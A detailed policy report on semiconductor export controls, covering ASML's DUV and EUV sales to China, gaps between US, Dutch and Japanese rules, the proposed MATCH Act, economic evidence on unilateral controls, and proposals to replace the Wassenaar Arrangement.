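A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto a wafer. Only ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. In the best DUV machines, called immersion machines, a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. A factory can make advanced chips on an immersion machine by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

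ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure. The Wassenaar list already covered EUV machines, so the Dutch could use their ordinary licensing powers. The list did not cover most immersion machines, and Chinese factories bought those instead.

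The Netherlands and Japan had no equivalent to the US controls of October 2022. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but never published it, so outsiders have to infer its content from the national rules that followed. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its list from July 23, 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. From September 1, the Netherlands required licenses for certain deposition tools and for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. Neither government named China as the target.

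BIS added the newer immersion lithography machines to the CCL in October 2023, after the Dutch rule covering them had taken effect. The US rule also covered two older models that the Dutch government had left out, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government began licensing those models itself in September 2024, after which ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for export licenses. The Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025.

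The table shows how long the main differences lasted.

| Subject | US control | Dutch or Japanese control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain deposition tools | October 2022 | Japan in July 2023, Netherlands in September 2023 | 9 to 11 months |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | November 2023, for advanced factories | Netherlands in September 2024 | Almost 10 months |
| Servicing of machines in advanced Chinese factories | October 2022 | None equivalent | More than 4 years so far |
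| Named Chinese chipmakers | SMIC in 2020, YMTC in 2022 | None equivalent | 4 to 6 years so far |

The lists came to match fairly well, but the rules still differ on what companies may do for machines they have already sold and which customers they may deal with. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even if the equipment is a model their governments would no longer let them sell. This difference is substantial because chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, parts and software updates.

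The United States also restricts particular companies through its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American items. The Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 described equipment without naming factories. A machine outside the technical description could therefore go to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as easily as to a maker of simple chips for washing machines.

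### ASML's sales to China

ASML's sales are the most detailed public evidence of what happened while the gaps were open. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from the company's annual reports, and the later ones come from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

| Year | China's share of ASML's net sales | Changes in controls |
|---|---|---|
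| 2022 | About 14% | US controls in October |
| 2023 | About 26% | Dutch controls in September, US rule on older models in November |
| 2024 | About 36% | Dutch controls on older models in September |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Dutch controls on more measuring equipment in April |
| 2026 | About 20% (company forecast) | None on equipment |

China's share more than doubled in the two years after the United States acted, and it rose even more steeply for the machines that mattered most. China bought 26 percent of ASML's advanced immersion machines in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024, according to a report by the House committee on China that is summarized in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). An Economist article that Hindustan Times republished in December 2026 cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than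 twice as many as at the end of 2023.

The gaps account for only part of the rise. Some of it was stockpiling, because Chinese factories that expected tighter rules had reason to order early. Fully aligned controls announced months in advance would have caused a rush too. In 2023 many of ASML's other customers postponed deliveries, which let the company fill Chinese orders from earlier years. China was also building many factories for older types of chip, which no government was trying to stop. The fall since 2024 is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect the Dutch controls, the end of the stockpiling, or stronger demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere, which lowers China's share even if its purchases stay the same.

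The US controls of 2022 did not stop China from buying large numbers of machines that can help make advanced chips. The five largest toolmakers, three of them American, sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, according to the House committee. Much of that equipment was outside every country's controls.

### How US law reaches a foreign-made machine

BIS had used the foreign direct product rule for chips in 2022. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to chipmaking tools as well, because it found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. A foreign-made machine falls under the new rule if it meets three conditions:

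1. **Type of machine.** It matches one of certain paragraphs of 3B001 or 3B002. These cover some etching, deposition and lithography equipment, among other tools.
2. **Link to American technology.** The machine is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose main equipment is, or contains a part from such a plant.
3. **Destination.** The seller knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

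The last part of the second condition is the broadest. A modern chipmaking machine contains chips, and BIS concluded from supply chain data that chip factories almost everywhere use some American tools. It therefore tells exporters to treat even a single chip inside a listed machine as a "red flag", a warning sign they must resolve before shipping. In practice, very few machines could fall outside the rule for lack of any link to American technology.

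Under a separate test for American content, US law normally covers a foreign-made product going to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. BIS dropped this minimum for some lithography machines in 2023, and the December 2024 rule dropped it for the other listed tools. If a listed machine contains even one American chip of a kind described in the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the CCL, the whole machine is subject to the EAR.

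A companion rule covers more types of equipment, including less advanced tools, when the customer or another party to the sale has a "footnote 5" designation on the Entity List. BIS gives this designation to companies it associates with advanced Chinese chipmaking.

#### The countries BIS exempted

BIS then exempted companies in 33 countries, including the companies it most needed to reach, from the license requirement in the rule for listed tools. The exemption does not apply if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The 33 countries include Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. Companies in all 33 are also largely exempt from the footnote 5 rule. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33.

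According to BIS, the exempt governments belong to multilateral regimes and have the authority to control key tools. BIS did not require them to have used that authority for every item. South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar but is not exempt, so membership alone does not explain the exemptions. The Netherlands and Japan had already adopted controls after the 2023 understanding, and BIS probably wanted to avoid a dispute with them.

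A country outside the 33 can get an exemption from the rule for listed tools, one item at a time. It must put the item on its own control list and apply "the same license review policy" as the United States. This requirement is stricter than the one for License Exception IEC, which covers quantum and other items and requires similar technical limits but not similar licensing decisions.

Suppose a company in Singapore makes an etching machine described in 3B001, using chips from a Taiwanese factory that uses American equipment, and wants to ship it to a buyer in Shanghai. The company needs a license from BIS. If Singapore listed the machine and reviewed applications as BIS does, the company would apply only to its own government. A competitor shipping the same machine from the Netherlands needs no US license, even if Dutch policy is more lenient. But if the competitor shipped through a subsidiary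 in Singapore, the subsidiary would need one, because the exemption depends on where the exporting company is located.

The exemption gives Singapore a reason to copy the American control, since its government would then handle the licensing itself. The Netherlands has much less reason to go further, because Dutch companies already benefit from the exemption. BIS could change that by removing the Netherlands from the list, which gives Washington some bargaining power. The December 2024 rule left the disagreements over servicing and named factories largely unresolved, because ASML and Tokyo Electron both operate from exempt countries.

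### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had tried to impose controls on companies in allied countries before. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, did not restrict this equipment. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses, such as France's Alsthom-Atlantique, which made turbine rotors using General Electric's technology.

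European governments rejected the legal claim, which resembled today's foreign direct product rule. The European Community called the measures contrary to international law. Britain, under Margaret Thatcher, used a 1980 law to forbid certain companies from complying, and France ordered companies to deliver. When companies delivered, the United States cut them off from American goods and technology. In September a Dutch court ruled that Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of an American company, had to honor its contract with a French customer despite the American ban.

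Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied being a party to it. The pipeline began delivering gas to Western Europe in 1984.

The episode shows that allied governments can order their companies to ignore an American rule, and that this can make the rule too difficult to maintain. But allied governments do not always do this. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Taiwan's government did not tell it to continue. The European governments of 1982 wanted the pipeline built, whereas the Dutch government today shares part of Washington's aim and already restricts many of the machines in question.

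### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in both houses of Congress in April 2026. It would set a deadline for the allies and end the arrangement in which Dutch and Japanese companies follow looser rules. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

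1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories that the law covers.
2. They start talks with allied supplier countries immediately. By day 90 they brief Congress on progress and on "positive incentives" that might help.
3. By day 150, BIS tightens US controls on American equipment. For each allied country, the two departments certify either that it has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed.
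4. If diplomacy has failed, BIS must claim jurisdiction over the equipment from that country, restrict its sale to China and refuse licenses to service machines in the listed factories.
5. If the country later adopts matching controls, BIS may lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has seriously weakened its controls.

The departments could extend the 150-day period once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and told Congress how they were preventing stockpiling in the meantime.

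The bill's reach is even broader than the 2024 rule's. It covers foreign-made items with any American content, and items containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. If that jurisdiction were in doubt, BIS could instead restrict the components that a foreign machine needs. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as South Korea's Samsung.

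The U.S. House version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time and is less strict on several points.

| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to sell covered equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | License, with a policy of denial | License |
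| Chinese chipmakers covered by name or reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House version is tougher in one respect. The Senate bill requires BIS to act against an ally's exports only after the departments certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could decline to certify this, although it would then miss the certification deadline. The House version requires BIS to act unless the departments certify that all allied supplier countries have adopted the controls. One option it mentions is removing existing license exemptions for allied countries, which could end the special treatment of the 33.

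The House text is less clear on servicing. Its operative clause requires only a license, but a later reporting clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications under the same standard as equipment sales, which is a presumption of denial. A company could therefore need a license that BIS would usually refuse. The text also provides that nothing in it directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls do not match in practice. A government that wanted to avoid imposing the rules might cite that provision, although it is hard to reconcile with the duty to extend them.

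#### The defense bill

The sponsors sought to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House had approved its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reports, and leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to accept the addition of three chip bills. Eastland describes them:

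- The **MATCH Act** covers chipmaking equipment. The negotiators softened its treatment of servicing, so toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.
- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies to advanced chips in foreign data centers.
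- The **Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.

People familiar with the talks said the three bills had otherwise changed little. The negotiators had not yet released the full text, which was expected within days, so it was not yet certain which deadline for allies they had chosen. The Economist article puts the deadline at eight months, which fits both the House's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

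As of December 5, none of this was law, because both chambers still had to pass the defense bill and the president had to sign it. The previous year, Nvidia and the White House had succeeded in keeping another chip measure out of the final bill. If the MATCH Act passes, BIS will lose some of the freedom it has had with its unilateral entries. ChinaTalk points out that no future administration could loosen the covered equipment controls on its own, although under the House version those controls would lose their statutory protection after five years.

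### The arguments over the bill

The bill's sponsors want American and foreign companies to compete on equal terms. The House committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American firms. The complaint of unequal treatment is fair for servicing and for sales to named factories, but less convincing for the whole market because, according to the Economist article, Applied Materials still earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. The bill would also restrict more American equipment.

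The second argument for the bill is that China can get around partial controls. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers worry companies such as SMIC buy equipment for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one. Controls on whole companies and their affiliates would prevent this better than controls on individual plants. SMIC already uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

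Opponents answer that the existing controls are working better than this suggests. The Economist article reports that only about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer made in this way are usable, compared with a normal 80 percent, and quotes an analyst who thinks Chinese factories cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have. But low yields raise the cost of Chinese AI chips without preventing their production. A government willing to subsidize the losses can make up for some of the waste by running more machines, so the number of machines China can buy and maintain still matters.

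The first Dutch objection concerns sovereignty. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Netherlands formally rejected the bill in November. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill was coercive and would damage trust among democratic allies (letter quoted in Handelsblatt, *Chipkonzern*). The European Commission agreed, and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*).

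The sponsors can reply that the bill puts negotiation first. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path", and a country that adopts its own controls keeps authority over its licensing. This answers only part of the objection, because the ally would choose which law to use, but Washington would set the deadline, the equipment covered and the outcome of most license applications. Šefčovič also said there is "no leakage" from Europe. That may be true of illegal exports, but the American complaint is mainly about sales and servicing that European law allows.

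Critics of the bill usually put ASML's lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, argues that China will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market anyway. If he is right, the bill would only make ASML lose that revenue sooner. But several more years of Chinese sales would still be worth a great deal to ASML, and nobody knows how quickly Chinese competitors will catch up.

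The strongest disagreement is over Chinese substitutes. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Without ASML's technicians, Chinese companies might also take the existing machines apart to learn how they work.

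The sponsors' best answer is that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before these controls. BIS writes that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Bernstein's figures cannot separate the effect of foreign controls from that of subsidies, because both increased during the period they cover. The controls probably make Chinese factories more willing to try domestic machines, but also make those machines harder to build by cutting off foreign parts and expertise. Which effect is larger probably depends on the tool. Chinese etching machines already have a sizable market, while Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* found no confirmed use of a Chinese immersion lithography machine in production.

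Both versions of the bill try to address this by covering equipment that China cannot yet make in adequate quantity and quality. The Senate bill defines adequate quantity as 75 percent of demand from the countries of concern. But it applies the test as of the day the law takes effect, and it lists all immersion lithography machines regardless of the test. A tool could therefore stay controlled after China learned to make a good equivalent, when the control would mostly hurt Western sellers. The House version does not fix the test to that date, but it also names certain equipment outright.

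The bill would also harm industries other than toolmaking. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which cars and household electronics use, and relies on DUV machines to expand that production. The House version also mentions optics and lasers as components to review, so it could affect ASML's German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Under decrees from 2026, China can severely punish a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could be unable to obey one government without breaking another's law, as European turbine makers were in 1982.

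European governments have not settled on a response. France's trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available but that Paris would not react impulsively. One such instrument, from 1996, forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws, but the EU would first have to add the American law to its list. The Dutch cabinet has sent Congress its own letter of protest. Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML as leverage. American chipmakers also need ASML's machines to make their most advanced chips.

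## The case for and against acting alone, and proposals to replace Wassenaar

When the United States lists an item alone, the result depends above all on whether buyers can get a substitute from another country, as in the argument over ASML. If they can't, the control can work without other countries' agreement, but it may stop working after some years if substitutes appear. The proposals to replace Wassenaar are attempts to bring in the other suppliers before that happens, without giving Russia a say.

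### What acting alone offers

BIS can list an item within weeks, whereas CSIS estimates that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years. Speed matters most when buyers could stockpile the item or when manufacturers replace it every year or two. It matters little if another country sells something similar.

The United States can avoid Russia's veto by acting alone or with any group of allies, so the veto is not a reason to leave out Japan or the Netherlands. Acting without allies also frees the United States from their objections, which may be about the item's commercial value to them.

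The case for acting alone is strongest for a chokepoint, an input that few countries supply and that the buyer cannot make. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), which supports the bill, says chip controls helped give the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, against 15 percent for China. American companies also spend far more on data centers, so these shares don't measure what the controls contributed.

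Chokepoints can weaken as the buyer develops its own products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Even so, the chokepoint may still hold. The Foundation puts Huawei's reported output of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 at less than 1 percent of the production of American-designed chips, after adjusting for quality. Both figures can be right, because Chinese suppliers can win half of a market that the controls have kept small. The amount of computing power matters more to a military or AI developer than the domestic share of sales.

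A unilateral entry gives allies finished text to copy, as the EU did with the American measure of chip performance. This saves time for governments that already want a control, but it doesn't give reluctant governments a reason to act.

### What acting alone risks

Besides the immediate loss of sales to foreign competitors, Wolf warns that a unilateral control gives companies a lasting reason to develop the technology outside the United States and without American parts. He accepts that some unilateral controls are justified but argues that all of them eventually become ineffective and counterproductive, at a rate that depends on the technology.

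Companies stop using American parts sooner when an alternative exists and costs less than dealing with US licensing. Replacing an American sensor in a finished product may take one redesign. Removing a chipmaking machine from US control is much harder, because escaping the 2024 foreign direct product rule would take a supply chain with no American tools. The rule's breadth makes it hard to avoid but also gives foreign companies and governments more reason to try.

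The same lost sales may also leave companies with less money for research, which they pay for out of revenue. A firm that loses Chinese customers may then develop its next product more slowly, unless it can sell to someone else. An AI chip designer that already sells every chip it can get made loses less from a closed market than a toolmaker with spare capacity.

Allied resentment is harder to measure. Wolf argues that allies will adopt a new control only if they believe it serves their own security, not just to help American industry. He wants Washington to spend much more time persuading them and listening to their economic concerns. The H200 arrangement has probably made allies harder to persuade, since the United States now takes a share of the revenue from sales that it had restricted on security grounds.

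### Evidence that foreign suppliers fill the gap

Wolf told Congress's China commission in 2024 that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly, so the best evidence comes from outside economists. None of the studies below compares a unilateral entry with a multilateral one for a similar item, which would be the most direct test.

The closest study is a European Commission working paper, *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). It examines US measures that restricted particular products for all Chinese buyers, leaving out those aimed at named companies. The paper uses monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in 32 product categories, from January 2017 to August 2024. For each measure, it compares exports of the restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries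 and with exports of unrestricted semiconductor products to China. This removes changes that affected a product everywhere or all semiconductor trade with China.

They estimated these changes in exports to China:

| Exporter | Chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Down 21.6% to 36%, depending on the method | No significant change |
| The other six together | No significant change in value | Up 66.2% |
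| EU | – | Up 139% |
| Japan | – | Up 65% |
| Singapore | Up 36.7% | Up 94% |
| Taiwan | Down 25.8% | Down 37.7% |

The 66.2 percent increase is worth about $11.45 billion a year. The estimated increase falls to about 37 percent in a stricter version that allows for changes in Chinese demand for broader product groups. This smaller effect is still large and supports the argument that other suppliers benefit when the United States acts alone.

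US equipment exports did not fall significantly, so the other countries mainly captured growth in Chinese demand rather than replacing American machines. Much of the EU's increase was probably ASML's lithography machines, which have no American equivalent. Japan's gains are more likely to have replaced American sales, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers. The product categories don't distinguish one type of machine from another, so they can't show how much replacement occurred.

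Chinese companies were also buying early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to impose their own controls. Some of the measured increase therefore came from the prospect of allied controls rather than the lack of them. The largest effect, 74.2 percent, followed the US measure of November 2023, after both allies had begun to restrict equipment.

*The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), a shorter version of the study, concludes that unilateral controls "may redirect supply chains rather than constrain them". This conclusion fits the equipment results better than the chip results. Other countries' chip exports to China did not rise significantly in value, and Taiwan's fell. Taiwan's chipmakers depend heavily on American customers and technology, which probably made them more responsive to US rules.

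An earlier study, *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China* (Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, 2024), matched the CCL itself to trade data by linking the list's product names to 10-digit customs codes, partly by hand and partly with language models. It compared US exports to China with exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. Controlled products showed no significant fall in any of the study's six versions of the match.

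The study is weak evidence that the controls had no effect. In its broadest version, the matched codes covered about 40 percent of US exports to China, while exports under a BIS license made up only 0.72 percent in 2022. Most of the goods in the "controlled" group therefore probably needed no license, which would hide a fall in exports of the few that did. The study also mixes regime entries with unilateral ones and ends before the AI chip controls began.

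Substitutes can also come from the buyer's own country. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule on dual-use products with military applications in China, comparing firms that used the restricted goods with firms that used goods just outside the rule. The affected firms imported much less of the restricted goods, but raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. The increase in patenting does not establish that the firms developed working substitutes. The result is also an argument against controls in general, since a Chinese firm that had lost every foreign supplier would have even more reason to develop its own product.

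### Evidence on American revenue and research

The most widely quoted cost is $130 billion in lost market value, from a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or two similar lists, covering 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after an announcement, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or roughly $130 billion across all 156.

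American suppliers of Chinese companies listed by BIS saw their revenue fall by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent over three years, compared with similar American exporters to China. They also lost Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because the suppliers feared that these customers would resell the goods or soon face restrictions themselves. They did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries. Foreign suppliers of the listed companies earned more, especially those in allied countries.

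These careful estimates measure the cost of acting alone, since the United States compiles the three lists itself, but they cover restrictions on named customers rather than items on the CCL. An American company can still sell to other Chinese buyers when one customer is put on the Entity List, whereas a CCL entry may close the whole Chinese market to a product but let the company sell a weaker version, as Nvidia did with the H20. The loss from one kind of control is therefore weak evidence of the size of the loss from the other. The $130 billion figure also measures a fall in share prices over a few weeks, not lost sales.

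The R Street Institute, a think tank, uses the study's figures to argue against the MATCH Act. The figures show that American suppliers struggle to replace Chinese customers, but the study did not test what happens when foreign competitors are also restricted, as they would be under the bill.

The evidence on how export controls affect research is mixed. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which is separate from research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports no effect on innovation from recent chip controls. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), models a larger break with China, in which chipmakers lose revenue and cut research. With full decoupling, ITIF projects almost 500,000 fewer jobs in industries that depend on chips. This scenario goes beyond existing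 controls, which still allow a large trade in chips and equipment.

ITIF (2019) estimated that controls on emerging technologies could cost $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years and threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs, depending on how broadly the government applied them. BIS then used section 1758 on a few narrow items and did not impose the broad controls behind the higher figures.

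Older estimates also suggest that costs vary greatly with the controls. *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives* (Richardson and Sundaram 2013) reports that controls deterred $15 billion to $25 billion of US high-tech exports in the early 1990s, and considerably less later. It uses a model that predicts trade between countries from characteristics such as economic size and distance, and attributes any shortfall in actual exports to controls. Such a shortfall can also reflect anything else the model leaves out. CoCom was still operating in the early 1990s, so the higher estimate covers multilateral as well as unilateral controls.

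Even coordinated controls can be expensive for exporters. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on export records that include product classifications, found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also found that after the United States and the EU restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected US firms sold fewer other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls.

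Membership in a regime may increase trade with other members, a benefit that unilateral listing does not bring. Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports*, found that countries in the same regimes traded substantially more with each other between 1965 and 2010, an increase comparable to that from a trade agreement. One possible reason is that governments and companies sell sensitive goods more readily to countries with similar controls. But countries that already trust each other are also more likely to join the same regime, so it is hard to know how much of the increase the regimes caused.

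### Four alternatives to the present system

Supporters of new arrangements want to keep allied coordination without Wassenaar's delays. Their proposals differ mainly in how many countries would take part and how much each would have to promise.

| Proposal | Members | Decisions | Legal basis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar minus one | Up to 41 current members, without Russia | Consensus among the rest | National law; in the EU, joint declarations | Other members may stay out too |
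| New regime of technology suppliers | Democracies in Europe and the Pacific with advanced industries | Joint agreement under a new charter | New national laws allowing wider controls | Some allies do not want a group aimed at China |
| Small groups for single technologies | The few countries that supply each item | Agreement among those suppliers | National lists and US license exceptions | Leaves out later suppliers and transit countries |
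| Wassenaar for arms and existing lists, with new items elsewhere | All 42 for existing lists; allies for new items | Consensus in Wassenaar; separate agreement on new items | Existing commitments and national law | New controls have less support outside the West |

#### Wassenaar minus one

At a Trade and Technology Council meeting in January 2024, American and EU officials discussed operating the Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia, according to CSIS. Expelling Russia would require its own consent, so the practical option is for the other members to adopt controls that Russia has blocked.

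This would preserve years of technical work and keep wording that most suppliers already know. But CSIS warns that an attempt to exclude Russia could alienate other members and produce a "minus several" arrangement. Wassenaar's value comes partly from members such as India and Turkey, which might not join a group that the West had formed against Russia. The proposal also helps only when Russia is the obstacle, so it would not settle the US dispute with the Netherlands over servicing chipmaking tools.

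The EU's declarations are the closest working example, although they cover only EU governments. Some Swedish industry groups went further and asked the EU to set up its own export control regime, separate from Wassenaar.

#### A successor to CoCom

Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a new regime of "techno-democracies" just over two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Before the invasion, many allies had said that their laws largely limited them to controlling items on the existing regimes' lists. Their restrictions on Russia showed that they could change those laws when they wanted to.

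The new regime would adopt controls that fit an existing regime's purpose but that Russia or its allies block. It would also cover problems outside the existing regimes' mandates, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, the use of commercial products in human rights abuses, and supply chain security. Wolf and Weinstein exclude controls meant purely to protect domestic industry, though they admit the line will be hard to draw.

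They recommend starting with a limited agreement:

1. The allies record their existing controls on Russia in a common document.
2. They adopt a charter and give their agencies the legal power to control items, buyers and uses outside the existing lists.
3. They agree on a first joint control, probably on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes.
4. They coordinate enforcement, hire more technical experts and bring their licensing policies into line.

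In return, members would face fewer barriers to trade with each other, and most US controls on foreign-made items would not apply to exports from their countries. The United States has since offered parts of this bargain without a regime, through License Exception IEC and the exemptions for chipmaking tools.

Common licensing policies would be the biggest change from Wassenaar, which leaves decisions on sales to each member. They could close the gap over servicing, because members would have to treat similar requests alike. They would also limit the United States. If it had promised to follow a common policy on AI chips, approving H200 sales to China on its own terms would have broken that promise. An administration that wants to use its controls in bargaining may be unwilling to accept that limit.

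CSIS reports that experts doubt most governments would create a new institution, and that European allies are wary of controls that openly target China. Another objection is that many national laws rely on Wassenaar's lists, so abolishing it could leave gaps. That objection doesn't apply to Wolf and Weinstein's plan, which keeps all four existing regimes. By 2024 Wolf was willing to accept a looser, ad hoc group of Wassenaar members. He also called for a senior US envoy to work on it full time.

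#### Small groups and a two-track system

Small groups of countries could avoid the need for a single agreement covering every technology. CSIS describes a suggestion for "mini-regimes" modeled on the G7, plus technology suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Fewer members can exchange sensitive information more easily and reach decisions faster. This suits lithography, where a handful of companies matter, but is less suited to quantum technology, because new suppliers can appear in many countries and a group that left them out would soon have to expand.

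According to CSIS, experts see license exceptions for countries with equivalent controls as the most promising approach, because governments can join one item at a time. The United States still needs to know which companies and countries are important suppliers. If it misses one, the buyer can turn to that supplier even after the participating countries align their lists.

*Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, favors a permanent forum alongside the four regimes. EU members, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada already consult informally around regime meetings. A formal group could update technical descriptions, share information and discuss related matters such as investment in sensitive industries. Wassenaar would remain a place to talk to Russia and maintain the older lists.

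Governments need to do little to start this two-track system, since they don't have to leave or dissolve any existing regime. But Wassenaar could become less useful if members handled every important new item elsewhere. Companies would also have to follow lists with different members, exceptions and update schedules.

### Legitimacy outside the West

All these proposals would exclude some countries from decisions that affect what they can buy, a complaint the existing regimes already face. In 2022 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that criticized "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" and called for universal, nondiscriminatory agreements. The resolution passed with 88 votes in favor. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that Russia and South Africa supported it, although both belong to Wassenaar and the missile and nuclear regimes.

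The institute considers much of the criticism unfair, including the charge that the regimes act as a cartel. Wassenaar's defenders can at least answer that it is open to countries that meet its criteria and does not target any state. A group of Western allies with controls aimed at China would be harder to defend on those grounds. Governments excluded from the group might still copy its list, as Singapore, Taiwan and Israel copy Wassenaar's, but they would have less reason to see it as a neutral standard.

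Controlled goods often pass through third countries. CSIS writes that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. A US rule on foreign-made items can reach companies in some of these countries without their governments' support, but finding diverted shipments and inspecting buyers are much easier with local help.

Elcano suggests inviting outside countries to endorse a statement of principles in return for benefits such as technology, investment and help with enforcement. In an April 2024 report, Japan's trade ministry said the export control framework was "at a turning point" and, according to CSIS, named Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines as possible outside partners.

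### Government positions and progress in 2026

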